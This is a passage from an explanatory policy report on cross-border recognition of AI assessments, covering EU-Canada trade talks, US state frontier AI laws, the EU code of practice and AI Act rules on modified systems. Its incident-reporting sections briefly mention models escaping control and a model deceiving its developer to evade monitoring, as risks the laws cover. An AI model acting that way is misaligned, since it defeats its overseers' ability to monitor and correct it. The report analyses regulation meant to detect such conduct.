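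The digital trade agreement doesn't appear to fill the gap. Canada and the EU announced on 30 October 2026 that they had finished negotiating it (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement*, 2026). Its contents include data flows, electronic contracts and signatures, unwanted commercial messages and protection against online fraud, according to a summary of the Commission's description by Infocom, a Greek technology publication. The summary does not mention AI or conformity assessment. The text still needs legal review and translation into all EU languages before the Council and the European Parliament consider it.

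A source code clause in the planned EU-Canada digital trade agreement could still matter to assessors. *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit* (Kroet, 2026) reported that source code protection was among the open issues in August. Trade agreements often stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, usually with exceptions for regulators. The AI Act lets a notified body inspect training data and, if necessary, the trained model itself. An agreement without a suitable exception could therefore make it harder for assessors to do the work the EU wants to recognise them for.

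### Other possible partners

Article 39 is open to any country, but the EU's other close partners have different existing agreements with it. Japan has had an MRA with the EU since 2002. It covers telecoms equipment, electrical goods, and good practice in chemical laboratories and medicine factories, so the parties would have to extend it to AI. Neither South Korea nor Singapore has a general MRA with the EU. South Korea has a trade agreement, and Singapore has a digital trade agreement, which the EU published in January 2026.

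Britain's assessment bodies used to certify products for the whole EU, but they lost that status when the Brexit transition ended in 2020, and the trade agreement that followed did not restore it. Britain has one of the strongest government AI testing institutes, but under Article 39 its findings would carry no more legal weight in the EU than those of any other foreign laboratory.

### Why a common standard would not be enough

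If both sides tested against the same international standard, recognition would be much easier, as it is for countries that apply the same UN regulations on vehicles. Canada urged the EU in October 2025 to use international standards to implement the AI Act. The EU replied that its standards bodies always look at international standards first, but that those standards are not always suitable for high-risk AI.

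ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, shows the difficulty. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation writes a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that the organisation has this management system and follows it.

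The organisation decides which parts of its work the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It may also exclude some of the standard's suggested controls if it gives reasons. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate while accepting very different error rates in tools that screen job applicants. The certificate can show that each company has a procedure for finding discrimination, but not that either tool treats applicants fairly.

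When a notified body examines a biometric system under the AI Act, it must examine both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the biometric system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could save it some work on the quality management system but almost none on the technical documentation. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality-management standard for the Act, which suggests that they don't consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient even for quality management.

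Accreditation makes such certificates easier to trust across borders, but it doesn't add to what they cover. A national accreditation body checks that a certification company is competent, and accreditation bodies in different countries check one another. The International Accreditation Forum (for certifiers) and its sister organisation ILAC (for laboratories) created arrangements under which members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Lisbon can therefore have some confidence that an accredited auditor in Toronto did a proper audit. But the accreditation bodies examined only the auditor, and the auditor examined only the company's management, so it is possible that nobody in the chain tested the product the buyer wants.

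These arrangements also don't bind governments. An EU notifying authority can treat accreditation as evidence that an assessor is competent, but a Canadian accreditation cannot replace the agreement that Article 39 requires. If AI were added to the CETA protocol's list, accreditation bodies could do much of the practical work of vouching for assessors, as they already do for radio equipment.

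## Where do frontier AI rules already accept another authority's assessment?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and each law lets a developer meet at least one duty by following a federal rule instead of the state's own. None gives a foreign rule the same effect. An Illinois bill would have done so by accepting a promise to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but it stalled in May 2026. Government institutes test models together and exchange results, but they have no duty to act on them.

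### Three state laws that defer to federal rules

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The laws deal with catastrophes rather than everyday harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

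Developers must report to the state any "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures somebody. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

Under the California provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document to replace this duty. The federal text must set reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal text and then does so, California treats it as having met the state's reporting requirements, but not any other part of SB 53.

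The federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state might never learn of an incident. Its yearly summary, which covers only incidents the office has reviewed, would then omit it. New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting*, is almost the same, but it closes this gap by requiring developers that use it to send the state copies of their federal reports when they send the originals. A government that recognised foreign assessments could also ask for copies, with almost no extra work, and would then have the evidence if it wanted to reconsider its recognition.

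Illinois's clause refers to the whole act, so the federal rule must match more of it. The rule must include equivalent incident reporting, require independent third-party audits, and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.

| State duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | A federal rule can replace it | A federal rule can replace it, but the state gets copies | A federal rule can replace it |
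| Publish and follow a safety framework | The state rule applies | The state rule applies | A federal rule can replace it |
| Send the state summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | The state rule applies | The state rule applies | Unclear |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | A federal rule can replace it if it requires equivalent audits |

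All three laws treat a developer as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. The phrase matters most in Illinois, where several duties depend on it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads it as covering only the state duties that correspond to something in the federal rule. A developer could argue instead that full compliance with the federal rule counts as full compliance with the act, including duties such as whistleblower protection that the federal rule need not contain. The law firm's reading fits the words better, but Illinois could have avoided the argument by listing the duties the clause covers.

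The audit condition doesn't quite match the rest of the act either. Illinois's own yearly audit checks compliance with the section on frameworks and publication, but the federal rule must require audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. The state agency will have to decide how to compare the two.

In all three states, a developer that has declared it will follow a designated federal guidance document breaks state law if it fails to do so, even if the document is voluntary. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state's own rules. This approach could work well with foreign AI rules, many of which are also voluntary. A government could let companies choose a foreign code and enforce it against those that did.

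California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies, which ends the developer's special treatment. Illinois's agency must update the guidance on its website, but the only ending the act provides for is the developer's own withdrawal, so it is unclear whether a developer could keep relying on a federal rule that the federal government had weakened.

The New York and Illinois clauses take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has used them yet. In October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. A federal reporting rule could qualify in California and New York if it were strict enough, but Illinois would also require it to cover risk mitigation and audits. The Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one federal text, but it can't do so until one meets every condition.

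The states probably looked to federal rules because developers would otherwise have to report the same incident twice within one country, and because Congress could override state law anyway. The method of comparison would work just as well for a foreign rule.

Foreign work can still count in Illinois in less formal ways. A developer can meet the duty to publish a report on a new model with a system card written for another purpose, if the card contains the required items, including the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, and the languages it supports. A foreign authority could compare this information with its own conditions, though the model may support a language in which nobody has tested the safeguards.

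An auditor under the Illinois act could also be foreign. The act requires auditors to be competent and independent of the developer but, unlike the EU's rules for notified bodies, does not specify where they must be established. Developers may require reviews at their own offices or restrict note-taking to protect secrets and national security, and these limits could be tighter for a foreign auditor.

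Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its duties and assesses its internal controls. The report would therefore not be a finding that any model is safe, although Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as safety audits of frontier models.

### The Illinois bill that would have accepted the EU's code

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026 as SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish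 a report on the model.

A developer with a similar protocol could also have met these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements or by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework would have counted as well.

Under the bill, a developer had to agree to be bound by the EU code but did not have to comply with it. Under the three enacted laws, only what the developer actually does counts. The federal route had a similar weakness, because the agreement had to make evaluations possible but protection did not depend on their results. A court might still have found a developer reckless if it ignored an alarming result.

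The bill also did not specify which models the recognition covered. The EU code applies to models that a company places on the EU market. A developer could sign the code, release a new model only in the United States, and claim protection in Illinois for a model that nobody had assessed under the code. The bill did not specify a version of the code either, so it was unclear whether Illinois would have accepted later EU changes to it.

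The EU route would also have kept the evidence from Illinois. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reprints the relevant part of the code, provides for developers to send a detailed report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, under EU confidentiality rules, and to publish summaries only where necessary. A family suing in Illinois could therefore have lost its case because of a promise, when neither the family nor the state could easily check whether it had been kept.

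The bill would also have changed the code's purpose. In Europe, developers can voluntarily follow the code to show a regulator that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The bill would have let developers defeat claims for damages by promising to follow it, and few people would expect one document to settle both regulatory compliance and liability.

The code's coverage of risks was a smaller problem. According to a Commission statement quoted by ASIS International, those risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and harm to fundamental rights. The code would have covered much of what concerned the bill's sponsors, and it requires more work than the bill's protocol and report. The code differs more clearly from the state laws in which incidents developers must report.

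| What happens | EU code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, which raises catastrophic risk, but no harm follows | Not on the list | Report within 72 hours |
| A chatbot's bad advice leads to one death | Report within 10 days | No report |
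| A model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid | Report within 2 days | Report within 72 hours if the harm is catastrophic, or if a loss of control injures somebody |
| A model's use breaches fundamental rights obligations | Report within 15 days | No report |

The EU list is much broader, but it omits deception by a model that has not yet caused harm, which is perhaps the most useful early warning on the Illinois list. If the Illinois legislature extended its equivalence test to foreign rules, the EU code would probably fail because of this omission. The code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death would also be too long, since Illinois allows three days for the deaths it covers. A state could sensibly accept EU reports of thefts and ask for its own report on deception.

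SB 3444 never reached a committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official history. The Senate extended its deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April, which caused an outcry. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a report that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time. In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators that the company did not support the bill's liability protection. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier AI safety and to harmonisation with emerging national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

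The critics objected mainly to the liability shield, so the bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators oppose accepting the EU code. A state could accept the code in place of its own reporting duties without limiting the right to sue. But SB 315, which the legislature passed instead, has no provision for foreign rules.

### Outside evaluators and earlier assessments in the EU code

The EU code has its own rules about relying on other people's work. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. They assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

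Companies that sign the chapter must bring in independent external evaluators to test their models. The page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The company must include its justification in its report on the model, which the Commission's AI Office can read.

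The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why the company chose those evaluators. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, and passing on a report does not mean the company endorses it. A British or Singaporean tester's work can reach the AI Office this way and become evidence in an EU file, but the AI Office doesn't have to agree with it.

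After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A foreign authority can trust findings made under these rules more easily than those of a consultant who needs the company's permission to publish.

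Signatories must send the AI Office unredacted reports unless national security laws that bind them require redactions. This exception limits what the office can learn from foreign governments' tests. If an American agency tested a model in a classified setting, for example, the developer might have to remove the results from its report.

The code gives foreign government institutes a small official role. When signatories list the risks a model might pose, they must take into account relevant information from bodies such as the international network of AI institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed those bodies for that purpose. The network could add a risk to a company's list, but the company would still make its own assessment and the AI Office would still judge that assessment.

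Signatories don't have to repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. The "similarly safe" exemption goes further by allowing evidence about one model to count for another. Similarity depends partly on the two models' benchmark scores, which can miss differences between them.

The Illinois bill had a much looser version of this idea. It would have let a developer skip the protocol and the report if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference between its new model and one it had already evaluated itself. The developer would not have had to give the state any reasons, whereas the EU code requires a company to justify the comparison in writing to a regulator. An authority elsewhere that relies on a signatory's assessment should check whether outsiders tested the model on sale or only the similar one.

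### Agreements between institutes

Governments have been signing agreements on AI testing quickly, but the commitments in them are modest. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) dates from March. According to the department's announcement, the areas of collaboration include joint research and exchanging information on evaluations. The department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a similar agreement with Britain, signed in May, under which the two countries share information about best practices for testing. Neither agreement includes accepting the other country's results among its stated aims.

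Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed the British agreement. A new institute probably gains more from learning how an experienced one tests models than from a promise to accept its findings, which Australia could use anyway.

Britain and Canada have come closest to discussing recognition. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, set out earlier plans for research and the development of standards. The two countries' October 2026 agreement on interoperable standards added recognition as an aim, but for "appropriate AI security practices". Even if they achieve that aim, Canada might recognise that a company protects its models well without accepting a British finding about what those models can do.

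The rest of the October agreement is about exchanging evidence. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint includes a plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Intelligence officials could see results that their country's product regulator could not cite in a public decision. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A Canadian who had worked on a British test would know its weaknesses far better than someone who had only read the summary.

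A useful finding can influence other governments without any agreement. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall then said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A Canadian bank regulator, for example, could use such a finding to warn its banks the same day.

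Such findings depend on access to the models, which the developers' home government can influence. In October 2026 a British newspaper reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had then reversed the request. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment.

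If the report is right, a request from the US government could have stopped Britain from testing new American models before their public release. Any country that relied on British tests would have lost them too, though it had no part in the dispute.

Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Canada endorsed a France-led declaration in November 2026, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Global News. The signatories said they would work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format that lets readers compare models. They also promised more information sharing and early warning of serious cyber incidents and losses of control.

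The repository could solve a basic problem for regulators in small countries, who often can't tell whether two developers tested for the same risk. But it would hold only non-sensitive information, which would exclude many details of the tests for the gravest risks. The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His objection applies more to the promised warnings than to the repository, which could be useful even if only a few companies contributed good information.

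### OpenAI's proposals for audits and federal use

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a US federal law that would create some of the conditions for recognition. It calls for yearly independent audits of large developers, based on common standards "that allow for interoperable audits across jurisdictions". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop standards for technical assessments and certify the firms that carry them out. Other governments could then rely on CAISI's certification, as they might on the certification Singapore plans for its testing firms.

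Common standards would help most with questions about the developer itself, but even here the requirements differ. An Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's requirements. Signatories of the EU code must also assess, at least once a year, whether their safety framework is adequate for the risks their models pose. A company can fully comply with a weak framework, so an audit designed only for Illinois would not establish whether the framework is adequate.

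OpenAI also wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a foreign authority could not assume that a model on sale in the United States had undergone a federal evaluation.

OpenAI proposes a stricter rule for federal agencies. They would ban frontier systems from government computers and devices unless the systems had undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". The evaluation should cover the system as deployed, including its safeguards, and not just the underlying model. Because CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, many of its existing results would not be enough on their own.

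The proposal doesn't specify who would do the recognising or whether a British or Japanese evaluation could qualify. If only CAISI's evaluations counted, the rule would favour companies that already work with it, including OpenAI, and could exclude foreign developers without such a relationship. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. That would leave the deeming clauses in California, New York and Illinois with little or no effect, and Congress would have to decide whether a foreign assessment could count. The blueprint is a company's proposal, so it doesn't currently require any agency to accept an assessment.

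## What happens when the use or the system changes after recognition?

Recognition covers a particular system and a particular use, but a developer may later retrain the system, or a customer may use it for a purpose that nobody assessed. The EU AI Act has detailed rules for both cases. Legislators wrote them for systems assessed under EU law, so they don't determine when one country should stop relying on another's assessment. They do specify who has to act after a change, which an authority that recognises foreign assessments also needs to know.

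### Who must act under the AI Act

The rules start from the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider, not the customer, sets this purpose through the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk from the start. Excluding medical use in the terms of service wouldn't help a company whose advertisements show doctors using the product. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

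Sales materials therefore also matter to a recognising authority. The assessors in country A may have read a file that describes a customer-service tool, while the company's sales staff in country B promise much more. An official in B can compare the local advertisements with the assessed purpose in an afternoon, without access to the model.

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). *Recital 128* (European Commission) is broader because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. An update that turned out to be harmless could count under the recital but not under the article, which is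 the binding text. In practice, a provider can't know that an update is harmless before testing it.

The line is hard to draw even for an ordinary product, such as Schnurr's example of a system that screens job applicants. An employer might lower the shortlisting cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which changes who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. It is not yet clear which side of the line either change falls on.

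If somebody other than the provider makes the change, the responsibility can move. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of that provision, a distributor, importer, deployer (the organisation using the system) or other third party becomes the provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
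- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, even if it changed only the system's purpose. Switching a system from one ordinary use to another does not impose these duties.

The original provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help its successor. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this help includes technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Most careful companies will probably do so, because the statement also helps keep their product out of the high-risk category. A customer that ignores the statement becomes responsible for a system it didn't build, and may have no right to the documents it needs to assess that system.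 Schnurr notes that Article 25 separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on information and access. That duty has no such opt-out, but it is unclear whether it applies here.

After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, whether the system goes to new customers or stays with its current one. This may take less work than it sounds, because the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, says that nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. A country relying on a foreign assessment could do the same, for example by keeping the findings about the developer's security and asking for new results on accuracy.

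The exception for planned changes covers systems that keep learning after release. Changes in their behaviour don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. Schnurr points out that the provider can choose how broadly to define that assessment. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to check beforehand whether the plan allows too much change.

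A well-planned change to one system can also cause problems in another that has not changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, within its plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something different from those used to validate it, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification. An authority that recognised an assessment of the alarm system would have to know about the scoring system to see the problem.

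Small updates can also add up. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules but suggests checking periodically whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from keeping routine updates outside the rules, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the advice. A recognising authority could easily adopt the periodic check by comparing the current version with the one the assessors examined, rather than with the previous one.

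High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are subject to them only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption refers to changes in design, not purpose. For some years, buyers in the EU may therefore encounter high-risk systems that nobody has had to assess under the Act.

### The one-third test for general-purpose models

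General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a modified one with. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't address who is responsible when somebody modifies or fine-tunes such a model. European Commission guidelines (2025) fill part of the gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute, measured in arithmetic operations, that went into training the original.

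For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is

10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

The guidelines allow companies to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. In one example, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an Nvidia H100 chip and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 3.3 × 10^25 operations would take about 19 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running for more than two years.

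Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a bank trains it on a million customer conversations of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, going through them three times. That makes 6 billion tokens. For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines approximate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives

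6 × 10^12 × (6 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^22 operations.

This is about 0.04% of the original training compute, and the bank would need roughly 900 times as much to reach the threshold.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the original figure with the level at which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, currently 10^25. The threshold is then 3.3 × 10^24 for any model with systemic risk. A company that can't estimate the training compute of a 10^26 model therefore becomes its provider at a tenth of the compute that a better-informed company could use. The bank would still be about 90 times below this threshold.

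The test still stands in late 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, and that the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission has said it may change its approach as modifications use more compute.

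A modifier above the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. Below the threshold, the guidelines are unclear about who is responsible for the modification. A customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service may not count as the modifier, because the Commission considers who controls the model's weights an important factor.

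The one-third test would be a poor rule for ending recognition because it measures how much computing went into a modification, not how the modification changed the system. Even light fine-tuning can alter a system's risks. A country that let recognition survive every modification below the threshold would be accepting nearly every fine-tuned version of a model based on tests of the original.

### How medical, data and frontier rules handle change

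US medical device law also separates changes to the product from changes to its use. The manufacturer of a device cleared under the 510(k) procedure must seek a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. Because this rule is poorly suited to frequent software updates, Congress in 2022 let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the device.

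The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For example, the plan for a stroke-detection program might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set.

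The FDA can reject a plan for future changes that is too loose, whereas under the AI Act most providers of systems for listed uses approve their own plans. A recognising authority should therefore accept planned changes only if an outsider has reviewed the plan and the plan sets the pass marks in advance.

US law is much more relaxed about changes made by users. Doctors may generally use a cleared device for an uncleared purpose on their own patients. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if it shows that it intends that use, for instance by promoting it, but not merely because it knows doctors do it. Under the AI Act, a clinic that used an ordinary AI system for a new purpose could become its provider. The American approach depends on a licensed doctor who can judge the risk and is answerable for the result, so it would be a weak safeguard for a chatbot operated by a receptionist.

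The EU-US Data Privacy Framework has more graduated rules for changes in the use of personal data. A certified company may not process data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, unless the person authorises it. If the new purpose is compatible but "materially different", the company must first let people opt out. For sensitive information, such as health data, it needs their express consent. For example, an American employer that holds a French employee's address for payroll must offer the employee a choice before using it for marketing.

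An authority could grade changes to AI systems in a similar way, asking only for notice when the new use is close to the assessed one and for a new assessment otherwise. Leaving the decision to the people affected would work less well because, although they can understand what it means for a company to send them advertisements, they can't easily judge whether a chatbot is accurate enough for a new task.

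The frontier laws in the United States require a new report instead of a new approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois act requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law firm's list of the act's definitions doesn't include "substantially modified", so developers will at first decide for themselves when an update needs a report. The abandoned Illinois bill SB 3444 would have given them more discretion by letting them rely on earlier evaluations if they foresaw no material difference.

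Illinois also counts compute differently from the EU. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model comes under the law. The Commission's one-third test instead compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original model, so it is worse at catching a developer that builds up a model in stages.

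### One assistant, four changes

Suppose assessors in country A test an English-language customer service assistant used by adults and find it acceptably safe. Country B, an EU member, recognises the assessment when its public bodies buy such tools. The AI Act doesn't require an assessment for ordinary customer service, only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Suppose also that this happens in 2029, when all the Act's high-risk duties apply.

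| What happens | Should recognition survive? | What the AI Act requires | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the assistant | Yes, if the update follows a plan that the assessors reviewed. Otherwise, only after a retest | No new assessment | The vendor |
| The vendor offers it in Polish | In English, yes. In Polish, not until somebody tests it | No new assessment | Anyone who sees the advertisements |
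| A bank fine-tunes it for credit decisions | No | The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it | The vendor, if the training runs on its servers, and the authorities, if the bank registers the system |
| A clinic uses it for triage | No | The clinic may become the provider of a high-risk system and may need a notified body | Possibly nobody |

The vendor's update might change a list of opening hours or replace the underlying model. Country B can't rely on the AI Act's rules on substantial modification to distinguish the two, because those rules apply only to high-risk systems. Country B therefore has to require notice of new versions as a condition of recognition. If Country A's assessors kept their test code and settings, they can rerun the tests on the new version for much less than the original assessment cost.

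Offering the assistant in Polish may involve no technical change, since the model could probably answer in Polish all along. If B recognised "version 4 of the assistant" without naming a language, its recognition would then cover Polish conversations that nobody had tested. The joint tests by government institutes found much weaker protection against jailbreaking in some languages than in others, so B needs Polish results. If B has many Polish speakers, it can probably get those results more easily than A can. Recognition of the English service can continue in the meantime.

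The bank changes both the system and its purpose, but the new purpose alone would make the bank the provider, because assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. Like most providers of systems for listed uses, the bank can do the assessment itself, but it must also register the system in an EU database. The assessment from A is almost useless here, because a system that handles refund complaints well may still turn down creditworthy applicants from one part of town.

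The supervisor can also change. Under the amended Act, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include some systems provided by financial institutions. If the vendor developed its own model, the AI Office would supervise the assistant, while the national financial supervisor would normally supervise the bank's version. The office in B that recognised the original assessment might be neither of these. The Act requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but they would have no reason to tell that office.

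The clinic's case is less certain. Sorting patients in emergency care is a listed use, but deciding who gets a routine appointment first may not be. Software that judges how ill somebody is may also be a medical device. If it is, the clinic would probably need a notified body to assess it. The clinic would also have to produce technical documentation for a product it bought ready-made, and the vendor may not help if it has ruled out high-risk uses. The clinic would be wiser to buy a product made for triage.

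The clinic may also start using the assistant for triage without anyone deciding to. It may have bought the assistant to book appointments, which is customer service. Patients describe their symptoms and ask whether they need to come in today, the assistant answers, and staff begin to arrange the diary around its answers. If nurses use it only to summarise messages and then set priorities themselves, it is unclear whether the purpose has changed. Schnurr finds the same uncertainty when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves.

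### New uses that leave no technical trace

A vendor can't detect a new purpose by comparing versions of its software. When the clinic uses the software for a new purpose, the code, version number and contract all stay the same. The usual remedies are usage terms, monitoring and notification, but each would miss many such cases.

Usage terms let a vendor forbid medical use and close the account of a customer who ignores the ban. They work best with customers who read them and have something to lose, such as banks. They don't require anybody to look for breaches. The European Commission would also disregard an exclusion that the company's own marketing contradicts. If the customer runs a downloaded copy of the model, the vendor has no account to close. Schnurr adds that providers don't yet know whether or how far they must back up their terms with technical safeguards.

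Monitoring can catch some forbidden uses that the terms don't prevent. A vendor that hosts its assistant could search conversations for them. But Schnurr thinks it may be impossible to follow every use of a general-purpose system offered to many customers, and that even a provider with few customers may see little of what they do with it. At the clinic, almost every message mentions an illness, including ordinary requests for appointments, so a simple filter would flag nearly all of them. A closer check would mean reading patients' private messages, which raises data protection problems.

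The AI Act does little to make people report changes to one another. Schnurr finds no direct duty on someone who modifies a system to inform the original provider. The modifier has to register a high-risk system, but the original provider and the authority that recognised the assessment would have to search the database to find it. A duty to notify them would be worth having and would probably work in the bank's case. It wouldn't help much in the clinic's, because people can report a change of purpose only if they realise they have made one.

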